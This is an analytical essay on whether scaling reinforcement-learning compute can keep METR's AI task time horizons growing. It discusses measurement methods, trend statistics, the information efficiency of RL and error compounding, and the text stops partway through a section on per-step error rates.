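# Can scaling reinforcement-learning compute sustain the growth of AI task horizons?

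## Time horizons, reinforcement learning and the compute behind them

An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes about half the time. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 for tasks in software engineering and related fields. The longest measured time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and about every three to four months from 2024.

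The faster growth began around the time AI companies started using reinforcement learning (RL) to train language models to reason at length before answering. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If RL caused the faster growth, anyone extending the trend several years ahead needs to know how much more growth RL can produce and how much it will cost.

### How METR measures a time horizon

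Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that vary widely in how long they take people. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. A program scores the result of each task.

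METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at most of the tasks. They earned bonuses for finishing and for beating others' times. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person cannot raise much. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

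Then the models try. Each works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read what comes back, and makes about eight attempts at each task. An attempt counts as a success if it reaches a threshold set at human performance. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

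Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. Each model has its own fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how fast $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

With natural logarithms, the same curve takes a simpler form in which the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $(h/t)^\beta$. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is the task length at which $(h/t)^\beta = 4$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply that $\beta$ is very close to 1. The model's chance of success therefore fell gradually on tasks beyond its 50% horizon, to about 33% (odds of one to two) on a two-hour task and about 20% on a four-hour task.

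The time a task takes a human is a useful measure of its difficulty for agents, meaning models that act over many steps. Longer tasks have more steps, and agents seem to fail less from lack of skill at any single step than from trouble stringing steps together, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The data support this measure fairly well. A straight line fitted to average success against the logarithm of human time has an $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

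METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several easy misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so the model does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems also do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them.

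Task horizons also depend on whose time is measured. The people METR timed were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tried five real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour for a capable newcomer, and an insider might need only minutes.

In early 2026, METR moved from its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), to a larger set, TH1.1, with 228 tasks. TH1.1 still has few very long tasks, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results become more sensitive to analytical choices as models complete more of the tasks. When METR corrected one statistical mistake, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

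METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

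Equal steps on the scale may still not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty climbs steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and some of that growth may have been easier to achieve than the same proportional gain at longer horizons.

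### From doubling times to yearly growth

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The slope of the line gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the horizon calculation does not use release dates, so the method does not force the growth to be exponential.

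A doubling time of $d$ months multiplies the horizon by $2^{12/d}$ each year, so a doubling time of seven months gives a factor of about 3.3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figure, 3.6 months, which is a factor of about 10 each year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A one-hour horizon after three years |
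|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,024 hours |

METR counts 167 hours as a working month. Over three years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to most of a working week at the slower pace and to half a working year at the fastest.

Kwa and colleagues gave an example in which the growth rate matters much more than the starting point. Going from o1's 39-minute horizon to one working month requires about eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years at the old pace. It would take about seven months longer if METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, but another 4.8 years if the true doubling time were twice as long.

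The first version of the paper already contained a hint that horizons were growing faster. Models released in 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, or about 11-fold growth a year. Kwa and colleagues put little weight on this figure because only six models covered 2024 and early 2025, and they found the gap above the long-run trend line hard to distinguish from noise. A later revision added OpenAI's o3, whose horizon of about 110 minutes was clearly above the line ($p = 0.006$), yet the revised doubling time for 2024 models was longer, at 143 days, or about 6-fold growth a year. The team's 2025 estimates of the new pace therefore ranged from 6-fold to 11-fold growth a year, which suggested acceleration but left its size very uncertain.

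### What the compute pays for

Compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into a model, comes in three kinds here.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. For most of the period that the seven-month trend covers, the growth in training compute went into this stage. Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most impressive models grew by a factor of at least 10,000 from GPT-2 to early 2025.

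RL compute goes into the next stage, where the pre-trained model practises on problems and a program checks the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early account of this stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that rewarding outcomes was enough to make a language model write long chains of thought, the working it writes before its answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek gave the pre-trained model no human-written solutions to imitate. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the working was in the required format. A program checked each answer by comparing it with the known answer or by running the code.

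A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. DeepSeek's model began to recheck its own steps and try other approaches during training without being shown how to reason, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). It also produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released version, DeepSeek alternated RL with training on examples.

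Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model. The developer pays for pre-training and RL once per model and can spread that cost over every later use, but inference costs money each time. Writing ten times as many tokens on a problem costs roughly ten times as much.

RL can lengthen a time horizon in two ways. It can teach a model to make better choices at each step, so users can have it complete longer tasks at no extra running cost. It can also teach the model to write more before and between its actions, so part of the gain comes from inference compute that users must keep paying for. A single horizon figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

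AI models were cheap enough to run in early 2025 that spending on each task could have risen a good deal before people became the cheaper option. Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, the pay of a mid-level Google engineer, and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than 10% of what a person would have cost to do the same task.

### One coding task in an RL training step

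*Sandman* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure for such training, describes how the system runs a single task. The task consists of an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature), a copy of the code from before the fix, and tests that check whether a fix works. The training system puts the code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where the model runs commands and edits files over many turns. When the model stops, the system collects its edits as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the code in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there to determine the reward.

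In the usual setup, which *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) formalises, the reward is 0 at every step until the last, when it is either 0 or 1.

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself, because the task may have been easy. The common remedy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used. It runs the model several times on the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in four passes, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempt scores +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, before rescaling. The trainer then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens of the passing attempt slightly more likely and those of the failing attempts slightly less likely, and moves on to the next batch of tasks.

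For each update of its models, *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, used 32 problems with four attempts each and allowed up to 150 turns per attempt. Instead of running commands and tests in sandboxes, it had other models predict the results. Each small update therefore took 128 attempts and as many as 19,200 turns, and the only feedback was a pass or fail for each attempt.

The sparse verdicts cause two problems, and both plausibly get worse as tasks grow longer. First, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) observes, every step in an attempt shares one score, so the trainer cannot tell a good guess about the bug's location from a later edit that breaks the patch. Second, if all four attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such failures as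 a central problem for hard questions and cites one method that discards any question no attempt has solved.

### Three claims to test

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suggested that outcome-based RL might explain the faster growth in task horizons since 2024, and that it might be a one-time boost from easy gains. The argument that the trend will slow depends on three claims, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

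1. *RL on reasoning models caused the faster growth.* The timing fits. So does the subject matter: Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs and found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31, against 2 of 32 for o1, a reasoning model. But o1 was newer than GPT-4 in other ways too. Larger budgets could have produced the same curve, and so could algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that get more capability from the same compute.

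2. *The gains from RL are running out or becoming too costly.* RL may have started as a small part of the training bill, which a company can multiply many times before anyone in finance objects. Once it is a large part, each further multiplication costs real money. The price may also show up after training, if longer tasks need so much inference compute that the cost ratio climbs towards 1.

3. *Growth in time horizons will therefore slow.* *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the move to TH1.1, put the current pace at about ten times a year and predicted a return to something slower in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending. That does not follow from the first two claims alone. Better algorithms could make up for dearer RL, and AI systems that do part of the research could speed up the search for them. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute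 to slow the trend somewhat, but they also thought that training models to act over many steps was more likely to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level than to leave it there.

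## Statistical studies of the trend: did growth speed up with reasoning models?

Time horizons have grown faster since some point in 2024, and the main attempts to explain the speed-up as a measurement artefact have not succeeded. Its cause is harder to identify from the trend. The speed-up began at roughly the time reasoning models appeared, but estimates of when it began differ by six months, and AI companies changed several other things in the same period.

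### METR's new tasks and the pace since 2024

On METR's first task suite, TH1, the horizons of models released since the start of 2024 doubled every 109 days. When METR moved to the larger TH1.1 suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time fell to 89 days. This raised estimated yearly growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold.

TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time partly by giving some older models lower horizons, which made the trend line steeper. Over two years, a doubling time of 109 days produces 6.7 doublings and one of 89 days produces 8.2, so the revision multiplied the estimated growth over that period by about 2.8. Because METR kept the same method, the 20-day difference roughly indicates how much the choice of tasks can change the trend.

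By contrast, the statistical correction of March 2026 slightly slowed the estimated growth, because it lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, according to METR (2026). Even if the newest models lost the maximum of 20% and the oldest lost nothing, the trend would lose only a third of a doubling over two years, and the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

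The bigger problem was a shortage of tasks that the best models could not do. By February 2026 even TH1.1 was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This made the estimates imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The central estimates imply that the horizon doubled in two months, but the interval is consistent with anything from almost no growth to almost four doublings between the two models.

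The logistic curve shows why the interval is so wide. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 67% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon completes 80%. On one-hour tasks the figures are 94% and 97%. Telling the two models apart takes many long tasks, and TH1.1 has few. Repeating the same tasks is of limited help, because a model tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Cotra points out that human completion times are also more often guesses for long tasks. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the chart.

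In November 2026 METR published results that include a new suite, TH2. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth was still exponential, although models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is almost the same as the old TH1 figure.

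The rise in the estimated doubling time from 89 days to 110 is not evidence of a slowdown, since the switch from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered the estimate by just as much. TH2 matters because it makes the estimate less dependent on the handful of longest tasks in TH1.1. All three suites put the doubling time somewhere between three and four months, so the fast pace looks well supported, though the exact number of days remains uncertain.

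### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A steeper line through recent points can arise by chance. Two lines will always fit a set of points at least as well as one, because they can follow the noise more closely. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI addressed this by testing which curves best predicted results not yet used to fit them.

It used four measures of capability:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.
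- METR's 50% time horizon came from TH1.1. Epoch took its natural logarithm, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line.
- A mathematics index combined several benchmarks, from competition problems to FrontierMath, a set of very hard questions. A statistical model estimated each AI's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question.
- A similar index used WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

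For each measure, Epoch fitted the eight curves below, where $y$ is the score and $t$ is time.

| Curve | Form | What it means for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | One constant pace |
| Reasoning split | A separate $a + bt$ for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | A possible change of pace at some date |
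| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Acceleration at a compounding rate |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | An infinite score at the date $t_0$ |

Because the horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve here means a horizon whose doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

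Epoch used a test called expanding-window cross-validation. For time horizons, it first fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and measured the curve's error in predicting later models. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and predicting again until the data ran out. It measured errors on the next model alone and over the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen the six-month error beforehand as its main measure. A curve that fits noise in the earlier data does badly on this test, because the noise in later data is different.

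Epoch also tested its conclusions on four versions of the data, and they held up in all of them. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one of them by drawing a straight line between successive records so that companies could not appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

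On three of the four measures, progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the non-reasoning line would have reached and improved about two to three times as fast. If the doubling time on the slower line were seven months, it would be between 2.3 and 3.5 months on the faster one, roughly METR's range.

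The jump and the steeper slope need different explanations. Adopting a new method can lift every later model by the same amount, which produces a jump without changing the slope. A steeper slope that lasts a year and a half requires something that keeps growing over that time, such as the amount of RL compute, the quality of the training tasks, or the number of tokens the models write. So even if reasoning training caused the whole change, its introduction alone would not explain the steeper slope.

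Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the winning curve on each measure. Epoch tested the ranking by dropping single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. The ranking was uncertain enough that Epoch does not give a precise growth rate. The list of candidate curves also reflects some hindsight. A forecaster in January 2024 would not have known to fit a second line for reasoning models, and cross-validation cannot remove the benefit of knowing this in 2026.

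These curves describe past growth similarly but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the pace rose from 1.7 doublings a year in early 2024 to 3 a year in early 2026. If it then stayed at 3, horizons would double nine times in the next three years. If it kept rising at the same rate, as in the quadratic curve, they would double almost twelve times and end up more than seven times as long as they would at the constant pace.

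WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting it best and no sign of acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of work. If something general, such as better pre-training, had caused the speed-up elsewhere, one would expect to see it on WeirdML too.

I would read that as modest support for RL, were it not for two weaknesses in the comparison.

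Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change in pace. The cap of five attempts without tools also limits how much a model can gain from extra inference compute, so the result fits an explanation based on inference compute about as well as one based on RL.

### Dating the break

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should not have started before they existed. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

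An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024, which fits well with the arrival of reasoning models that September. But the same analysis found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before they arrived. The index had been rising by about 8 points a year and then rose by about 15, though Epoch AI warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The contrast is larger when models are divided by type. Epoch AI found that since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models.

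Neither date is firm, and simple geometry shows why. Two lines $a_1 + b_1t$ and $a_2 + b_2t$ cross at

$$t^* = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{b_2 - b_1}$$

When the two slopes are similar, a slight shift in either line greatly changes where they cross, and so the estimated date of the break. A 40% acceleration from a seven-month doubling time means going from 1.7 doublings a year to 2.4, a difference of 0.7. Raising or lowering one line by about a third of a doubling, or 27%, then moves the break by six months. Individual horizon estimates are often more uncertain than that, so measurement error could explain the gap between April and October.

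A period of slow growth before the break could also make the estimated break date too early. GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models when OpenAI released it in March 2023. If the longest horizon then barely grew for a year, the return to the earlier trend would look like an acceleration starting in early 2024, even if the lasting change in growth rate came later.

If the April date is nonetheless right, it would be evidence against long chains of thought as the trigger for the speedup, since no public model had yet learned to write them through RL. It would be weaker evidence against RL itself, because a company can use automatically checked rewards to improve a model's coding without teaching it to reason at length, and can do so months before it sells a model labeled as a reasoning model.

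The September date has a different weakness, which is that several things changed around then. Epoch lists three changes within a few months: companies scaled up inference compute, they used more RL after pre-training, and models began producing reasoning tokens. Because these changes nearly always came in the same models, a trend line drawn through reasoning models reflects all three, and no choice of curve can separate their effects.

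### Larger RL runs without large jumps

Another test is the size of the increase in horizon from one model to the next. If more RL compute strongly raises horizons, the first models trained with much more of it should have much longer horizons than their predecessors.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought a very fast year for horizon growth quite possible in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explains that such a year might have brought horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, up from o1's 39 minutes about eight months earlier. That increase was 1.8 doublings, and reaching eight hours would have taken twice as many, 3.6.

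Although companies had greatly scaled up RL, Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. The doubling time for task horizons had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This speedup could have been a one-time bump with the release of o3 in April 2025, followed by a return to near the old pace. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

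Growth since then has been faster. The whole period is also hard to explain with a one-time bump. From the start of 2024 to November 2026, task horizons would double 9.4 times at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 4.9 times at seven months. A single bump would have to make up the difference, a 24-fold increase, but the increase from o1 to o3 was less than threefold.

The absence of jumps is consistent with large increases in RL compute each producing a moderate gain, but not with RL compute translating directly into much longer horizons. Greenblatt also noted, as evidence in RL's favour, that GPT-5 probably did not rest on a much better pre-trained model, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from additional RL than from additional pre-training. Since horizons kept growing anyway, larger pre-training runs are an unlikely explanation for the growth in 2025, but inference compute and better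 algorithms remain possible explanations.

### The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems, by dropping METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models could do it.

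This could matter for 2024, because horizons crossed the flat stretch as they rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 39 minutes with o1. The effect is largest if no model improved on GPT-4 until the start of 2024, so that the whole rise took place in one year. That is 3.3 doublings, compared with 1.7 at the seven-month pace, and about 2.9 of the 3.3 lie below 30 minutes. If each doubling in the flat stretch took a little under half the usual improvement in ability, then ability grew no faster in 2024 than before.

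The best horizons at four points show that the same explanation fails for later growth. The figures for GPT-2 and o1 come from TH1 and the other two from TH1.1, so the growth rates are approximate.

| Period | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (February 2019 to March 2023) | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 to o1 (to December 2024) | 4 to 39 minutes | 3.3 | 6.4 |
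| o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 (to February 2026) | 39 minutes to 12 hours | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Most of the growth in the first period was below 2 minutes, and all of the growth in the last was above 30 minutes, so comparing the two largely leaves out the flat stretch. The doubling time still falls by more than half. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the last period's doubling time would be 4.6 months, still well below seven. If anything, the easy stretch made progress between GPT-4 and o1 look faster than it was, and the later speed-up look smaller.

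The distortion may barely affect METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons ($R^2$ = 0.996), probably because METR fits each model's curve to tasks of every length, from seconds to many hours, so one flat stretch has little effect on the result. A bend in METR's plot therefore reflects a bend in ability, even if the minutes on the axis are not quite right. On this evidence, the flat stretch explains very little of the speed-up METR measured, including in 2024.

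Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks that take humans more than about a day. If it levels off or rises more steeply in that range, a doubling of the time horizon would mean something different there. This concern applies directly to the tasks METR has since added.

### Errors in the human times

METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, but that time may come from a few attempts, or from an expert's estimate where too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian report that such estimates cover 29% of the tasks in TH1.1.

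ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the horizon estimates, which widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time barely changed. An error that makes all tasks look a third too short, for example, shifts every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect the slope of the trend line. An error can change the slope only if it differs between short and long tasks.

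ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, one such error that can't be confirmed or ruled out with the public data. Their times would then be shorter than a typical professional's, and METR would underestimate the horizons of recent models, which depend on those tasks. In that case, horizons have grown even faster than METR estimates.

Experts' guesses could also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating how long the longest tasks take. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after o1, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 2.6 hours, and METR's estimate of 12 hours would be too long by a factor of 4.6. ErnestScribbler's full factor for systematic error is 2.3. Applying it to Claude Opus 4.6 but not to o1 would reduce the newer model's horizon to about 5.2 hours, and the doubling time since o1 would still be under five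 months.

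## Theory: how much a model learns from long tasks, and how reliability lengthens them

In theory, RL should need more compute as tasks get longer, because a model learns very little from each pass-or-fail result and each result takes more compute to produce. But horizons could still keep growing. Errors compound over a long task, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

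### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pre-training does. Information is measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

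In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the model can soon guess much of a text from its context, so each token teaches it less than that. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a rough check, GPT-4's parameters could store about 3 bits for each token of its training data, though this doesn't show that it learned that much.

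In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a math competition, and at that length the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 outputs a million tokens per attempt on METR's tasks. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would provide up to 36,000 bits for the math problem and 3 million for the METR task.

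The reward provides a full bit only if the model passes half the time. In general, the most that one attempt can provide is the binary entropy of the pass rate $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ both terms equal 0.5, so $H$ is 1 bit. At $p = 0.01$ the terms are about 0.066 and 0.014, so $H$ is about 0.08 bits. A success would be very informative, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and an expected failure provides very little information. The model needs about 12 attempts to gain one bit. The formula is symmetric, so attempts are just as uninformative at a 99% pass rate, and training a fairly reliable model to be extremely reliable therefore takes many attempts.

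If a model passes a task 1% of the time and GRPO samples attempts in groups of four, 96% of groups contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from them.

### Why longer tasks make rewards dearer

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* infers from OpenAI's benchmark results that each further increase in RL compute yields less. To explain this, RL's disadvantage has to grow. If it were fixed, so that RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same information, ten times more compute would still yield ten times more information.

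Longer tasks could increase the compute needed for each reward. Suppose a company trains each model on tasks about as long as the model's time horizon, and the tokens in an attempt grow in proportion to the time the task takes a person. Each attempt still produces only one pass-or-fail reward. If horizons grow tenfold a year, each reward then takes ten times as much compute a year later.

Training compute grows only about fourfold a year. If RL's share of it stays constant, the company can collect 60% fewer rewards each year, and only a sixteenth as many after three years. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour and a half uses a million tokens. At that rate, one attempt at a task that takes a person a month would use about 110 million tokens and still provide at most one bit of information.

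The conclusion depends heavily on how fast the tokens used per attempt grow with the time a human would need for the task. If tokens grew only with the square root of human time, the compute needed per reward would grow 3.2-fold a year, and fourfold annual growth in compute would more than cover it. The two would break even if tokens grew with roughly the 0.6 power of human time. Ord's token counts can't show whether the companies are above or below that point, because they come from different kinds of task and one of them is a guess.

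### A few bits can be enough

Counting bits ignores what they are about, as Ord acknowledges. He says that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) takes the objection further. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works worse than RL in practice, even though imitation gives a signal at every token and should easily win on a simple count of bits. The essay's speculative explanation is that imitation also rewards the model for reproducing thousands of incidental choices, which drown out the few that decided the outcome. RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. With 128 attempts per update, as in the SWE-World training described earlier, ten updates provide at most 1,280 bits.

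*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how small a useful change to a model can be. The researchers froze a 7.6-billion-parameter language model and used RL to train just 13 new numbers, totalling 26 bytes, that adjust how its existing parameters work together. The model practised on 8,523 hard mathematics problems, making eight attempts at each in each of three passes through the data. The rewards could have provided at most about 205,000 bits of information, about as much as pre-training could get from a short novel at 3 bits per token.

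Training 13 parameters raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%. Training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55%, so the 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the full gain. In a separate comparison on grade-school word problems, RL with 13 parameters reached 91% and imitation of worked solutions reached 83%. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

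This is good evidence that a shortage of bits does not prevent large gains on tasks the model can already almost do. It is much weaker evidence about long tasks, because the model's answers were at most about 3,000 tokens long. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, in which case RL mostly had to bring out what the model had already learned.

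*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that RL gives a model little information and works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. Companies therefore first train models on examples of agents at work, so that some attempts succeed during RL. On this account, how far RL can extend the task horizon depends partly on the quality of those examples.

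Ord explains RL's success by saying that it teaches narrow skills in depth, and he expects the lack of information to show up as a lack of breadth. Horizons on METR's tasks could then keep growing quickly even if the theory is right, because companies train on the same kind of task, software with automatic checks. The absence of a speed-up on WeirdML would fit this pattern.

### Partial credit and shorter tasks

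A company can also get more information from the same compute, for example by rewarding partial progress. A reward with many possible values could in principle carry up to 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

The number of separate checks may matter more than the precision of a single score. If a program could check the work after each portion that would take a person an hour, a 100-hour task would provide up to 100 bits, and the information per token would no longer fall as tasks grew longer. This requires tasks with intermediate results worth checking. Tests can often check the separate parts of a large piece of software, but it's much harder to check a research project partway through when its early choices prove good or bad only at the end.

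Another way is to train on shorter tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to longer ones. Ord warns that a model learns less from tasks it usually passes, which is true per attempt but not per token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 80% of tasks about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. An attempt at a task with an 80% pass rate provides up to 0.72 bits, compared with up to 1 bit at the 50% horizon, and uses about a quarter of the tokens. The shorter tasks can therefore provide almost three times as much information per token.

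How much training on short tasks helps with long ones depends on why models fail at the long ones. If they fail because of slips that could happen in any hour of work, practice on one-hour tasks should help with ten-hour tasks. If they fail because they lack skills that short tasks never require, such as keeping a design consistent over weeks, they need at least some practice on long tasks, which is expensive.

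### How small errors limit long tasks

The simplest theory of long tasks treats them as chains of ordinary steps. If a model fails at each step with probability $q$, and any failure ruins the task, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $(1-q)^n$. The longest task it completes with probability $s$ then has

$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-q)}$$

steps. For a 50% chance and a small $q$, this is close to $0.69/q$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

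| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 11 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |

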